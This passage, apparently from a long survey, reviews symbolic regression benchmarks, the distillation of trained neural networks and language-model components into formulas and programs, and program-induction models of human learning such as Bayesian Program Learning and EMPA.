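SR-Scientist thus fitted 82 problems and found the right form for about 10. *SurfaceBench* (Kabra, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) tested methods on 183 three-dimensional surfaces, which proved no easier. Methods based on language models recovered the exact equation in 4 per cent of cases, and the other methods did so in 6 per cent.

A method can pass one test and fail the other. The formula x − 0.16x³ is within 1 per cent of sin x between 0 and 1, but at x = 3 it gives −1.32, while sin x is 0.14. The formula e^(1.05x) shows the reverse, as it has the same form as eˣ but is 16 per cent too high at x = 3.

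Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *L2G-SR*, use similar examples to argue that error alone is a bad guide for a search. They trained a neural network on 91.9 million pairs of artificial formulas. Given data and a candidate formula, the network estimates how many edits separate the candidate from the unknown true formula. Their system revises the candidate with the lowest error in half the rounds and the one with the lowest estimated edit distance in the other half. In one physics problem, it chose a candidate that predicted worse than always guessing the average, over one with a twentieth of the error. A single revision of the chosen candidate then fitted the data almost perfectly. When the team used error as the only guide, the share of physics problems fitted fell from 89 to 74 per cent.

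L2G-SR has the best fit so far on LSR-Synth. Using the small language model Llama 3.1 8B, it fitted about 86 per cent of the problems to within 1 per cent, ranging from 68 per cent of problems in biology to 100 per cent in materials. This test ignores the worst 5 per cent of the data points. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Harness-Model Evolution for Scientific Equation Discovery*, report 79.1 per cent on a stricter version that counts every point, though they developed their system's tools partly on the same benchmark. Both results measure fit, and a formula can fit the data well without being correct. In physics, L2G-SR's answers would need edits averaging about a quarter of the true formula's size to match it, even on a lenient measure that treats x² and x³ as the same.

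### What a fixed list of terms can do

The last row of the table casts doubt on whether high scores are a sign of scientific knowledge. To test how much success on LSR-Synth depends on a language model's knowledge of science, Yao and colleagues built a program that uses no such knowledge and has no information about what the variables mean. For each variable, it lists powers up to the third, standard functions such as sines, exponentials and logarithms, and some products with other variables. This gives 10 candidate terms for a problem with one variable and 60 for a problem with three.

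It then works like SINDy in reverse, starting with the plain variables and adding one candidate at a time. At each step it tries every candidate, refitting all the constants for each, and keeps the one that reduces the error most. It stops after at most five additions.

Yao and colleagues ran the same procedure with terms that a language model proposed, and with both lists combined.

| Source of candidate terms | Within 1 per cent | True form |
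|---|---|---|
| Fixed library | 77.7% | 19.8% |
| Language model, told what the variables mean | 49.8% | 8.1% |
| Language model, variables anonymous | 41.1% | 2.7% |
| Fixed library and informed language model | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Powers and products only | 27.5% | 1.6% |
| Powers and products, and informed language model | 58.1% | 10.1% |

The language model clearly did better when it was told what the variables meant. But over four runs of every problem, the fixed library also solved 254 of the 257 cases that the language model solved with this information. Adding the model's suggestions raised the score only when the researchers had first removed sines, exponentials and similar functions from the library.

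The explanation is that an equation can be new as a whole while all its parts are standard. The equations in LSR-Synth had to be plausible and solvable, so they mostly combine powers, fractions, exponentials and waves. Their novelty prevents a language model from reciting an answer, which is the benchmark's purpose, but a program can still assemble the answer from common parts.

The finding applies to one benchmark and two lists of terms, and the methods in the first table did not have equal computing budgets. The fixed library's lead in finding the true form may be larger than reported, because Yao and colleagues counted a formula as correct only if a language model judged it equivalent in all ten checks. Still, the library found the true form in only a fifth of cases, so a search can miss the exact form even when the problem is built from common parts.

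### When the new part is what matters

A better test of scientific knowledge would reward finding the unfamiliar part of a law. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, built such a test from 118 problems in current research. They started from a published formula, added new terms that make scientific sense, and hid the result inside a simulator. The language model starts with no data and has to choose which experiments to run, within a budget, before submitting a law.

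GPT-6 recovered the complete hidden law in 42 per cent of the problems, the best result among 14 models. GPT-4o-mini recovered none. GPT-6 did nearly as well, at 39 per cent, on problems whose published formula none of the models could recall. These results are far better than the single-digit ones on LSR-Synth, but the two can't be compared directly because the LSR-Synth results came from older or much smaller language models that used data they hadn't collected themselves.

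Remembering the published formula helped the models recover that part of the law but not the rest. On average, they recovered the published part 92 per cent of the time on the most familiar problems and 61 per cent on the least familiar. They recovered the complete law 12 to 13 per cent of the time on both. In one problem, based on the law for how light dims as it passes through a liquid, all 14 models found the published part and none found the complete law.

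### Noise, missing variables and rival formulas

These benchmarks mostly use clean data and give the search all the relevant variables. Real measurements are noisy, and noise badly degrades methods that need rates of change. In the decay example, rounding the readings could cause an error of at most 0.05 in a rate. If the readings were taken ten times as often, the same rounding could cause an error of up to 0.5, about half the smallest rate in the table.

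Guimerà and Sales-Pardo describe a more basic limit. Above a certain level of noise, no algorithm can identify the true formula from the data, however long it runs. Close to that level, quite different formulas have nearly the same description length. The formula with the shortest description isn't always the true one.

Having many variables makes the search slower as well as less certain. In *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression*, Saveliev, Holt and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on a genetics dataset with 263 variables measured at each site. PySR did not finish within three hours. In their own method, IGSR, a language model proposes terms, and the program removes each one in turn to measure how much the predictions worsen, then keeps the six that matter most. Going from 10 to 263 variables increased IGSR's running time by only about a quarter, presumably because a language model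 can judge from a variable's name and description whether it is worth trying.

An unmeasured variable is a different problem, because more data may not help. Suppose the decaying quantity above is a radiation detector's reading. The source may be decaying at a rate of 0.2, or it may be decaying at 0.15 while the detector loses sensitivity at 0.05. Any two rates that add up to 0.2 give the same readings. The position paper *Position* (2026) makes the general point that even unlimited data from one way of measuring can leave several mechanisms possible. The formula −0.2x correctly describes the readings, but it can't be used to predict what will happen if someone replaces the detector.

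Formulas can also differ because the search settled for a substitute. Saveliev and colleagues ran IGSR 25 times on simulated lung tumours under chemotherapy and radiotherapy, for which they knew the equations. In 12 runs it found all six of the terms that had a noticeable effect. In the other 13 it replaced the true growth term, x log x, with a mixture of √x and log x, where x is the volume of the tumour. The predictions of the substitutes were somewhat worse but still good. Someone who read only one of those 13 equations would get the wrong idea of how tumours grow. (The true equations had a seventh term, with a small coefficient, and no run found it.)

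Comparing the runs helps a reader judge which terms to trust. The terms for how the drug clears from the body and how radiation kills the tumour appeared in all 25 runs, which is good reason to take them seriously. The growth terms deserve more caution because they varied from run to run.

Testing an equation outside the range of the original data can also expose a substitute. *A-SR* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compiled such tests, using a measure of error in which 1 is no better than always guessing the average. On a problem about the growth of bacteria, PySR's error rose from 0.04 within the range to 1.01 outside it, while LLM-SR's rose only from 0.02 to 0.03. Perhaps the language model's knowledge of biology led it to terms that also hold outside the range. On real measurements of aluminium under tension, both methods' errors were 2.5 to 4 times as large outside the range as within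 it.

As in the board games, a planner may well encounter situations that the records don't cover, and an equation that only approximates the true one is least reliable there.

### Two results on real data

In the second half of their benchmark, Huang, Liu and colleagues gave language models real scientific data and asked them for formulas that predict better than the published ones. They scored each formula separately for scientific validity, using requirements from the literature, such as sensible behaviour at extreme values.

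On a problem in nuclear physics, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance, a sharp peak at a particular energy, that does not exist. Anyone judging by accuracy alone would have chosen this formula, but it failed the validity checks. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in accuracy, the more accurate one was also the more valid one only 53.6 per cent of the time (counting ties in validity as half), barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

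A discovery about RNA polymerase II, made with IGSR, fared better. This enzyme copies genes into RNA and often pauses along the way. Saveliev and colleagues used IGSR to find an equation that predicts the strength of the pauses from the surrounding DNA sequence and various chemical marks. In the resulting equation, the terms for DNA methylation, one of those marks, lowered the predicted strength overall. This suggested that methylation within genes suppresses pausing, which biologists had not established.

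To test the idea, the team treated human colon cancer cells with a drug that removes methylation and mapped the pauses again. In both repetitions of the experiment, pauses were more frequent and stronger than in untreated cells, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance.

The equation was less stable than this success might suggest, with the methylation effect appearing in 7 of 10 runs on the original data and 6 of 10 on a second set. Saveliev and colleagues recommend treating the equation as an approximation that suggests hypotheses, not as the exact mechanism. Their experiment tested the direction of one effect, which the equation could predict as long as its methylation terms had the right sign.

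## Turning trained neural networks into equations and programs

Symbolic regression works poorly with many variables. Neural networks can handle thousands, but nobody can read their weights. *Symbolic distillation* combines the two by first training a network, then fitting a formula or program to the network or one of its parts. We can learn about the network from this formula or program only to the extent that it is *faithful*, meaning that it reproduces what the network does.

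### Fitting one part at a time

The standard recipe comes from Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*:

1. Train a network whose structure suits the problem.
2. Run it on sample data and record what goes into and comes out of one component.
3. Use symbolic regression to fit a formula to those records.
4. Put the formula in the component's place and refit its constants.

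*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) turns this method into a software package that uses PySR for the third step. After a formula replaces part of the network, the rest can keep training to compensate for any errors the formula introduced.

Cranmer and colleagues tried the recipe on simulated particles that pull or push on each other. In their network, an *edge model* takes the properties of two particles and outputs a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up the messages arriving at each particle, and a *node model* turns the sum into an acceleration. Newton's mechanics has the same structure. The forces on a particle from all the others add up, and dividing the sum by the particle's mass gives its acceleration. The training data contained accelerations but no forces.

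The division into two parts makes the search much easier. Suppose the true law has the form

acceleration = a(Σ b(particle, neighbour))

and there are N candidate formulas for each of a and b. Someone searching the raw data has to try every pairing, which makes N² combinations. With separate records for each part, the candidates for b can be tested alone and then the candidates for a, which makes 2N. If N is a billion, that is two billion formulas instead of a billion billion.

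There is also a reason to expect the messages to be forces. The node model receives only the sum of the messages, yet it has to give the right total for any set of neighbours. It can do this only if its output for two messages added together equals the sum of its outputs for each one. If the message also has as many components as space has dimensions, it must be the true force, possibly rotated or stretched. For particles joined by springs, one component of the message was

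1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

where Δx and Δy are the separations and r is the distance. Apart from the tiny constant, this is the spring law measured along a tilted axis.

Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with four kinds of force in two dimensions and two message components for each force, so there were eight formulas to recover. In the table, a formula counts as recovered if it had the right form, even if it contained a small spurious constant or left out one direction.

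| Limit on message size | Formulas recovered | Prediction error, charged particles |
|---|---|---|
| None (100 numbers) | 4 of 8 | 18.2 |
| Fixed at 2 in advance | 8 of 8 | 19.1 |
| Penalty on large messages | 6 of 8 | 18.1 |
| Gradual pruning to 2 during training | 8 of 8 | 19.4 |

All four networks predicted about equally well, but the one with no limit yielded only half of its formulas. A network's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether its components contain readable formulas.

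For two of the forces, the recovered formulas also lacked the mass of the particle being pulled. The force is proportional to this mass, but the acceleration is the force divided by it, so the mass cancels. The edge model had learned the acceleration each neighbour causes, which works just as well as learning the force, though calling its output "force" would be slightly inaccurate.

### A formula that beat its network

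Cranmer and colleagues then tried a problem with no known answer. In a simulation of the universe, dark matter gathers into clumps called halos. The team used nearby halos to predict how dense each halo's surroundings are. The formula they extracted had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula scientists had designed by hand.

To test how well the formula generalised, they removed the 20% of halos with the densest surroundings, trained a new network on the rest and extracted another formula. The new formula had the same form as the first.

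| | Error on training data | Error on the densest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula is a better theory of dark matter than the network is, and for the same reason it describes the network poorly. A scientist would be happy with it, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know how the network will behave, because it doesn't show that the network does badly on dense regions.

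### Right dynamics in the wrong coordinates

The particle networks received positions, masses and charges as separate inputs. When a network has to find its own variables, the formulas can be much harder to recognise. Tan and colleagues tested this with the Lorenz system, a chaotic system described by three short equations. They mixed its three variables into ten readings, each a random weighted sum, and trained a network to compress the readings into three numbers and predict how those numbers change.

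One of the textbook equations says that x changes at a rate of 10(y − x). If we call the network's variables a, b and c, the first equation that Tan and colleagues extracted was

rate of a = (11.59 − 0.14c)(c − a) + (0.82b + 4.16)(0.50c + 0.61a + b + 7.09) − 34.48

Much of the difference comes from the choice of variables. The network's variables are mixtures of the original three, and many other mixtures would have given equally good predictions. The textbook equations have seven terms in total, but they can have up to thirty when rewritten in mixed variables. As with "grue", the length of a law depends on the vocabulary used to state it.

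The remaining differences from the Lorenz equations are errors. Two of the extracted equations contain cubic terms, which no mixing of the variables in the Lorenz equations could produce. After a suitable change of coordinates, the extracted equations still trace the two lobes of the Lorenz attractor. The network predicted the training trajectory better than the equations did, but the equations had much lower errors than the network over 200 new trajectories. So did a version in which the researchers retrained the layers around the equations.

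### Formulas inside a language model

Language models are far larger than these networks. Most are *transformers*, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and *MLP* layers process the information at each token separately. Tan and colleagues replaced MLP layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model with 28 such layers.

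Each MLP layer takes in 1,536 numbers, which is too many for symbolic regression, so the researchers kept only the 32 directions in which the inputs varied most and the 8 in which the outputs varied most, and fitted eight formulas per layer. They used *perplexity* to measure how much this worsened the model's predictions. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The unmodified model had a perplexity of 10.8.

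The table shows how much perplexity rose as more layers were replaced, starting with those that mattered least. In the "compression only" condition, the original layer still ran, but on the compressed numbers. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of the rise in perplexity from deleting layers that the formulas avoided.

| Layers | Compression and formulas | Compression only | Layers deleted | Damage avoided |
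|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 21% |
| 4 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.82 | 33% |
| 7 | 6.38 | 10.06 | 9.26 | 31% |
| 10 | 19.72 | 58.73 | 40.82 | 52% |

When one layer is replaced, compression accounts for all of the increase in perplexity. Tan and colleagues conclude that compression is the main obstacle. But that layer contributes so little that deleting it raised perplexity by only 0.57, and replacing it with formulas avoided a fifth of that increase. In the model's second layer, which matters more, compression alone raised perplexity by about 5, and adding the formulas raised it by 1,982. The table omits that layer because of the order in which layers were replaced.

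Even where the formulas work, it is unclear what a reader would learn from them, because each variable is a weighted sum of 1,536 unlabelled numbers.

### Programs for attention heads

Attention layers may be easier to describe, because what they do has a plain meaning. Each layer contains several *heads*, and for every token, each head divides its attention among the tokens in the text, in shares that add up to one. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) uses a language model to write Python programs that predict these shares from the text alone.

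They recorded each head's attention on simple children's stories and gave the strongest connections to Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote a program and revised it once after seeing its best and worst predictions. Doing this for 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150. The score for each program is the overlap between the real and predicted attention:

overlap = Σ min(real, predicted) / Σ max(real, predicted)

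Suppose a head gives 0.7 of its attention to the first token and 0.3 to the previous one, and the program puts all of its attention on the first. The smaller values at each token add up to 0.7 (0.7 + 0) and the larger ones to 1.3 (1 + 0.3), so the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54.

For 96 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 and nearly all of those in TinyLlama, the best program was one written for a different head. With the best program for each head, the average overlap was 69 per cent in GPT-2, 74 per cent in TinyLlama and 79 per cent in a Llama model with three billion parameters. BERT, whose heads also attend to later tokens, was much harder to fit. Many of the heads that the programs fitted well do something very simple, such as attending mostly to the first token.

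Hayes and colleagues then replaced heads in the running models with the programs, starting with the best fits. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 16 per cent on average in the best case they report. They could replace up to 30 or 40 per cent of heads without a significant loss on question-answering tests, which they take to mean that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do.

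Their own comparisons suggest more caution. Replacing heads with programs of the wrong type raised perplexity by more than 1,000 per cent before a tenth of the heads had been replaced, so the choice of program clearly matters. But deleting heads did far less harm. In TinyLlama, deleting heads raised perplexity no more than replacing them with the right programs did, until about a quarter of the heads were gone. On the question-answering tests, the two methods scored nearly the same until about a third of the heads in TinyLlama and half of those in GPT-2 were gone. If a model does as well without a head as with a program in its place, the test can't show that the program captured the head's role. The programs did have a clear advantage on perplexity in GPT-2 and Llama.

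A program of this kind also covers only part of what a head does. It predicts which positions the head attends to, but the information the head copies from them still depends on the original weights.

### Decompiling a whole transformer

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, start from the opposite end. They translate the entire network exactly and then cut the translation down. Their language, D-RASP, has a few operations that mirror the parts of a transformer:

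- `select` scores how relevant each position in the input is to each other position.
- `aggregate` averages a variable over positions, using those scores as weights.
- An element-wise operation applies a function at each position separately.
- `project` turns a variable into scores for the possible outputs.

The first variables are the tokens and their positions. Each transformer layer takes the sum of the earlier layers' outputs as its input, so the translation needs a separate variable for every route information can take through the network. The researchers proved that the resulting program gives exactly the same outputs as the network if a fixed linear operation can replace layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers.

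The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. On the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer network became a 56-line program, and a four-layer network became a program of 16,201,616 lines.

Huang and colleagues shorten the program with *causal pruning*. They attach an adjustable gate to each connection and train the gates to shut off as many connections as possible while keeping the outputs close to the original. They prune in stages, so they never have to write out all sixteen million lines. They then try to replace the remaining matrices with standard operations, such as a test for whether two tokens are equal. For both networks that find the most frequent character, the program shrank to three lines, which count how often each character appears and choose the most common one.

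A decompilation counts as successful if, on at least 90 per cent of random inputs, the program makes the same prediction as the network at every position that counted in training. The networks were small transformers, trained on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 150.

| Tasks | Networks that coped with longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Networks that did not cope | Of these, decompiled |
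|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Some of the programs are easy to follow. To copy a string in which no token repeats, the network records at each position which token came just before. It then finds the position where this record matches the token it has just written, and writes the token at that position. Interpretability researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in large language models. Another network checks whether brackets are properly nested by counting opening and closing brackets, as a programmer might. Two others, trained on different nesting depths, strangely give the two kinds of bracket unequal weights and then need a more complicated rule to compensate.

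Huang and colleagues treat the failures as a finding, because a network that breaks down on longer inputs has probably learned a patchwork of special cases, which leaves no short program to extract. This is plausible, but the method also failed to decompile five of the networks that did generalise, so a failure doesn't prove that no algorithm is there. The pattern is also a problem for safety, because the method can't read the networks whose behaviour on new inputs is most worrying.

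Line counts can make the programs look simpler than they are. A line may contain a large matrix, or a function that the researchers couldn't match to a standard operation. In the program for sorting numbers, they worked out what one such function does by examining its outputs for twelve sample inputs.

### Networks designed for translation

Another approach is to change the network's design before training so that it is easier to translate. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen trained modified transformers that convert directly into readable programs. MIPS, a method Eric Michaud and colleagues published in 2024, instead translates ordinary recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a memory. It approximates the memory with whole numbers, then uses symbolic regression to find the rules for updating it.

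*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) presents the Discrete Transformer, which uses ideas from both. Every variable in it is a single number. Each attention head reads a number from one position, and each MLP unit usually combines two numbers. At the start of training, each of these choices is a weighted mixture of the options, and the researchers gradually sharpen it until one option has all the weight. After training, they check whether each head always reads from a fixed distance back or selects the largest or smallest recent value. They then use PySR to find a formula for each MLP unit, and trace the connections back from the output to produce a Python program.

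One task was to report whether exactly one of the last two bits is a 1. The extracted program was a jumble of decimals, including the line

V3 = ((V1 − 0.41) × ((V0 − 0.41) × 3.57)) − 0.61

but after simplification and rounding the whole program came down to x + y − 2xy, which is exactly right.

On 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the extracted programs were fully accurate on 20, compared with 21 for MIPS. They also came close to the correct values on five tasks with continuous quantities, which MIPS can't handle. The comparison leaves out tasks whose rules PySR could not express. On one task, about motion in a magnetic field, the extracted program was only 2 per cent accurate.

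Zhang and colleagues could also change which program they extracted. For a task about a spring, the network normally learned that each value is the previous value, minus the one before that, plus the current input. When they hid the two previous values, it learned a different but mathematically equivalent rule that uses the value three steps back and the last two inputs. An extracted program therefore depends on how the network was built as well as on the data, and its variables may not be the only natural ones.

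### What an orbit predictor has learned

In these studies, researchers mostly looked for formulas they expected to find. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used symbolic regression to test whether a model that predicts well had learned a physical law at all. They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly. They then trained it further to output the force of gravity on each planet, and ran PySR on those outputs.

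Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r². PySR found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When the researchers instead trained a model on the true masses, positions and velocities, PySR recovered Newton's law every time.

A formula containing the cosine of a cosine doesn't show that the transformer computes one, because symbolic regression always returns some formula, even if there is no law to find. Tan and colleagues saw something similar when they fitted formulas to the answers of a small Llama model that was multiplying three-digit numbers. PySR selected y × (x + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x)), although xy was also on its list. The sine term probably just fits the model's scattered mistakes. The five formulas for gravity likewise suggest that the transformer's answers followed no simple rule in terms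 of mass and distance.

A planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass when its sun is far heavier, so the positions contain little information about that factor in the force. This could make the task seem unfair, but a transformer that had learned the rest of the law could still have assumed an average planet mass. PySR should then have found a force proportional to the sun's mass divided by r², but it did not.

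Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame two design choices. The first is *tokenization*. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each a separate token, so the transformer began with no information about which bins were neighbours. In the published model, the best linear readout of a token's position explained only 86 per cent of the variation. Without accurate positions, a model can't calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

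Liu and colleagues used raw coordinates instead of bins. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away, but adding noise to the training inputs fixed this. These transformers predicted orbits better than ones that used bins, but they still did not clearly represent the force of gravity internally.

The second choice is the *context length*, the number of past positions the transformer takes as input. To find out what the transformer represents, the researchers used *linear probes*, which test whether a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers gives a particular quantity. A perfect probe scores 1.

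| Past positions visible | Force of gravity | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

For a short time step, the next position is roughly

2 × present position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A transformer given only two of a planet's positions has to compute the acceleration to predict the next one, so it needs something like Newton's law. With a hundred positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. The transformer that fit ellipses also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to a hundred positions is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two.

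This convincingly explains why an accurate predictor need not contain Newton's law, but it doesn't settle the whole dispute. Every sun in the new data has the same mass, and if the masses varied, two positions would not be enough to determine the acceleration. Probes also find only what researchers look for, and they can't show that the network uses what they find. Liu and colleagues did not extract a law from either transformer or repeat the test of training it to output forces.

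The result also shows that what symbolic regression finds depends heavily on the variables it is given. If a network has learned Kepler's ellipses, which are a correct and readable description of an orbit, a search for a formula in mass and distance might still find only nonsense.

### How to measure faithfulness

The easiest way to evaluate a translation is to compare its outputs with the component's recorded outputs, but this treats all errors alike, and a small error in the wrong place can ruin the network's output. Swapping the translation into the network measures its effect on that output, which matters more. This test means little unless researchers also report what happens when they delete the component, as Tan and colleagues and Hayes and colleagues did.

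When a formula replaces part of a trained network, its faithfulness to that part should be measured before any retraining. Otherwise the rest of the network can adapt to the formula, and the combined model may predict well even though the formula describes the original part poorly.

An average score can also hide the disagreements that matter most. A D-RASP program can pass the 90 per cent threshold while disagreeing with its network on one input in ten. Random tests may miss rare disagreements, just as random games missed the extra rule in the chess-like board game. But researchers can run the original network on any input, so they can search deliberately for disagreements, concentrating on situations that a planner is likely to reach.

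Alternatively, people could replace the network with the translation, in which case only the accuracy of the translation matters. This is realistic for the dark matter formula, which predicted better than its network outside the training range, but not yet for language models, where the translated parts still depend on a much larger network that nobody has translated.

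## Experiments on whether people learn by constructing programs

Nobody can read the human brain directly, just as nobody can read a neural network, and cognitive scientists study it partly by writing programs that perform mental tasks. They then test whether each program learns as fast as people do, gives the same answers and makes the same mistakes.

Some of them also propose that people's concepts are themselves programs. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1975 that people think in a mental language, the *language of thought*. In the modern version of this idea, that language resembles a programming language. *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "lift", which might be a small program built from CAUSE, GO and UP. Learning a concept would then mean finding a program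 that explains the examples a person has seen. For messy domains such as handwriting or falling objects, the program would be probabilistic.

If people learn by constructing programs, code may be the natural form for a world model that people and machines share, because a reader could match parts of the program to parts of their own understanding.

### Learning a letter from one example

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, tested the idea on handwritten characters. Their model, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), represents each character as a program for drawing it. It builds a new character in four steps:

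1. Choose the number of strokes, and the number of smaller pen movements in each stroke.
2. Pick each movement from a library of common ones, with probabilities that depend on the movement before.
3. Set the exact shape and size of each movement.
4. Choose where each stroke begins, which can be a fresh spot or the start, the end or the middle of an earlier stroke.

Running the program draws one example of the character. Each run makes the pen wobble a little, shifts the strokes and may stretch the whole character before putting ink on the page, so no two examples are identical. The probability of the whole process is

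P(program) × P(drawing | program) × P(image | drawing)

BPL learned these probabilities from 964 characters in 30 alphabets, using recordings of people's pen strokes as well as the finished images.

To recognise an unfamiliar character from one image, BPL first searches for the five programs that best explain that image. It then adjusts each program to fit a second image, within the normal variation of handwriting, and calculates how probable the second image is given the first. In one example, the logarithm of this probability was −646 for an image of the same character and −1,276 and −1,794 for images of two different characters.

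The test used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems. People and models saw one image of a new character and had to find the same character among 20 from its alphabet. Random guessing would be wrong 95 per cent of the time. Lake and colleagues also retrained some models on only five alphabets, which is closer to most people's experience. The last row comes from their later review, *The Omniglot challenge* (2019).

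| | Errors, 30 training alphabets | Errors, 5 training alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.0–4.3% |
| Standard image-recognition network, 2015 | 13.5% | 22.3–24.0% |
| Prototypical network, retested for the review | 13.7% | 29.3–30.8% |

The best network of 2015 had an error rate of 8 per cent, with extra training images. People may be able to do better than their result in the table, because they answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate.

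BPL's advantage came partly from building characters out of parts. A version that had to draw every character in a single stroke had an error rate of 14 per cent. But BPL was also trained with the pen strokes, while the networks were trained only on images.

Lake and colleagues then had people and BPL draw new examples of a character after seeing it once. Judges who tried to pick out BPL's drawings were right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, and 59 per cent of the time when they watched films of the strokes being drawn. BPL missed features that people notice in characters, such as symmetry and parallel lines.

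Networks have since caught up on recognition. Rotating each training character by quarter turns gives four times as many characters to learn from, and one network trained on rotated and distorted copies cut its error rate to 1.5 per cent. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) describes a network that beat human accuracy without these extra copies, though it too began with some useful structure, a built-in method for comparing parts of two images. So recognition accuracy is no longer evidence that a learner needs programs. In their review, Lake and colleagues put more weight on the range of tasks BPL can do. They had set five, including drawing new examples and inventing new characters in the style of an alphabet, and by 2019 nobody had built a network that attempted all five.

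### A physics engine in the head

People can tell at a glance that a stack of dishes is about to topple. *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) proposed that they do this by running a rough mental simulation, like the physics engine in a video game. Because people see objects imprecisely, they would run it several times with the objects in slightly different starting positions.

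In the main experiment, 13 people looked at 60 towers of ten blocks and rated how likely each was to fall. For each tower, the model shifted the blocks at random by about a fifth of their shorter side, added a light push and ran a physics engine. Its rating was the share of blocks that fell, averaged over many runs.

Battaglia and colleagues then varied the blocks' weights and asked whether more red or yellow blocks would fall off a table if someone bumped it. The table lists the correlations between the model's ratings and people's average ratings, where 1 is perfect.

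| Question | Full model | Model with something left out |
|---|---|---|
| Will the tower fall? | 0.92 | 0.64 (no uncertainty) |
| Will it fall, with heavy and light blocks? | 0.80 | 0.63 (all blocks equally heavy) |
| Which colour will fall off the table? | 0.89 | 0.68 (obstacles ignored) |

The model without uncertainty gives the physically correct answer, so the first row means that noisy simulation predicts people's judgments better than the correct answer does. One tower in the set would stand, but almost any small shift would bring it down. People rated it among the least stable, as the noisy model predicted. The researchers estimated from the variation in each person's answers that people run only about three to seven simulations per judgment.

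### Learning a game in a few minutes

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Pedro Tsividis and colleagues compared the learning curves of EMPA, their game-playing agent, with those of 300 people. Twenty people played each of the 90 games. The researchers told them which keys to use but nothing about the rules. Every object was a plain block in a random colour, so its appearance gave no clue to what it did.

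EMPA's theory of a game lists how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and how the game is won or lost. With only ten kinds of object, more than 10³⁷ theories are possible. EMPA narrows them down by planning routes to objects it has not yet seen touch each other. The team calls this approach *theory-based reinforcement learning*.

To compare learners, the team multiplied the share of levels won by the number of levels won per step. Someone who wins all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 5/1,000. EMPA's score was within a factor of ten of the human score in 79 of the 90 games. DDQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, scored less than a hundredth of the human score in 67 games. In one game, where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median person. DDQN needed 250,000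 steps to win two levels and never won the other three.

This contrast is weak evidence about neural networks in general. People usually finished within 1,000 actions, when DDQN was still acting at random, and Tsividis and colleagues did not present DDQN as a theory of human learning. Removing parts of EMPA was more informative. When they replaced its purposeful exploration with random exploration, or removed its planning shortcuts, it failed about as many games as DDQN did. A model written as explicit rules was not enough for fast learning without good ways to test and use it.

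### Programs that edit programs

If people do construct programs, they need to find them quickly among an enormous number of possibilities. Rule and colleagues studied this with a guessing game in which a hidden rule turns one list of numbers into another, such as [1, 3, 9, 7] into [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7]. Participants had 11 attempts at each rule and saw the right answer after each one.

The 389 people in the analysis gave exactly the right list 52 per cent of the time, though the chance of guessing one is about 1 in 10³⁰. Nearly everyone worked out the doubling rule within three examples, but about half never discovered a harder rule that rearranges certain items and inserts a 4.

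The researchers' model, MPL, searches over *metaprograms*, which are instructions for editing a program. It can find the doubling rule, here called F, with three edits:

1. Copy the examples into the program as they stand.
2. Break each example into smaller ones, so that F[1, 3, 9, 7] becomes "1, 1, then F[3, 9, 7]", and F[3, 9, 7] becomes "3, 3, then F[9, 7]".
3. Compare these lines, keep what they share and put variables where they differ. The result is F[x, rest] = "x, x, then F[rest]".

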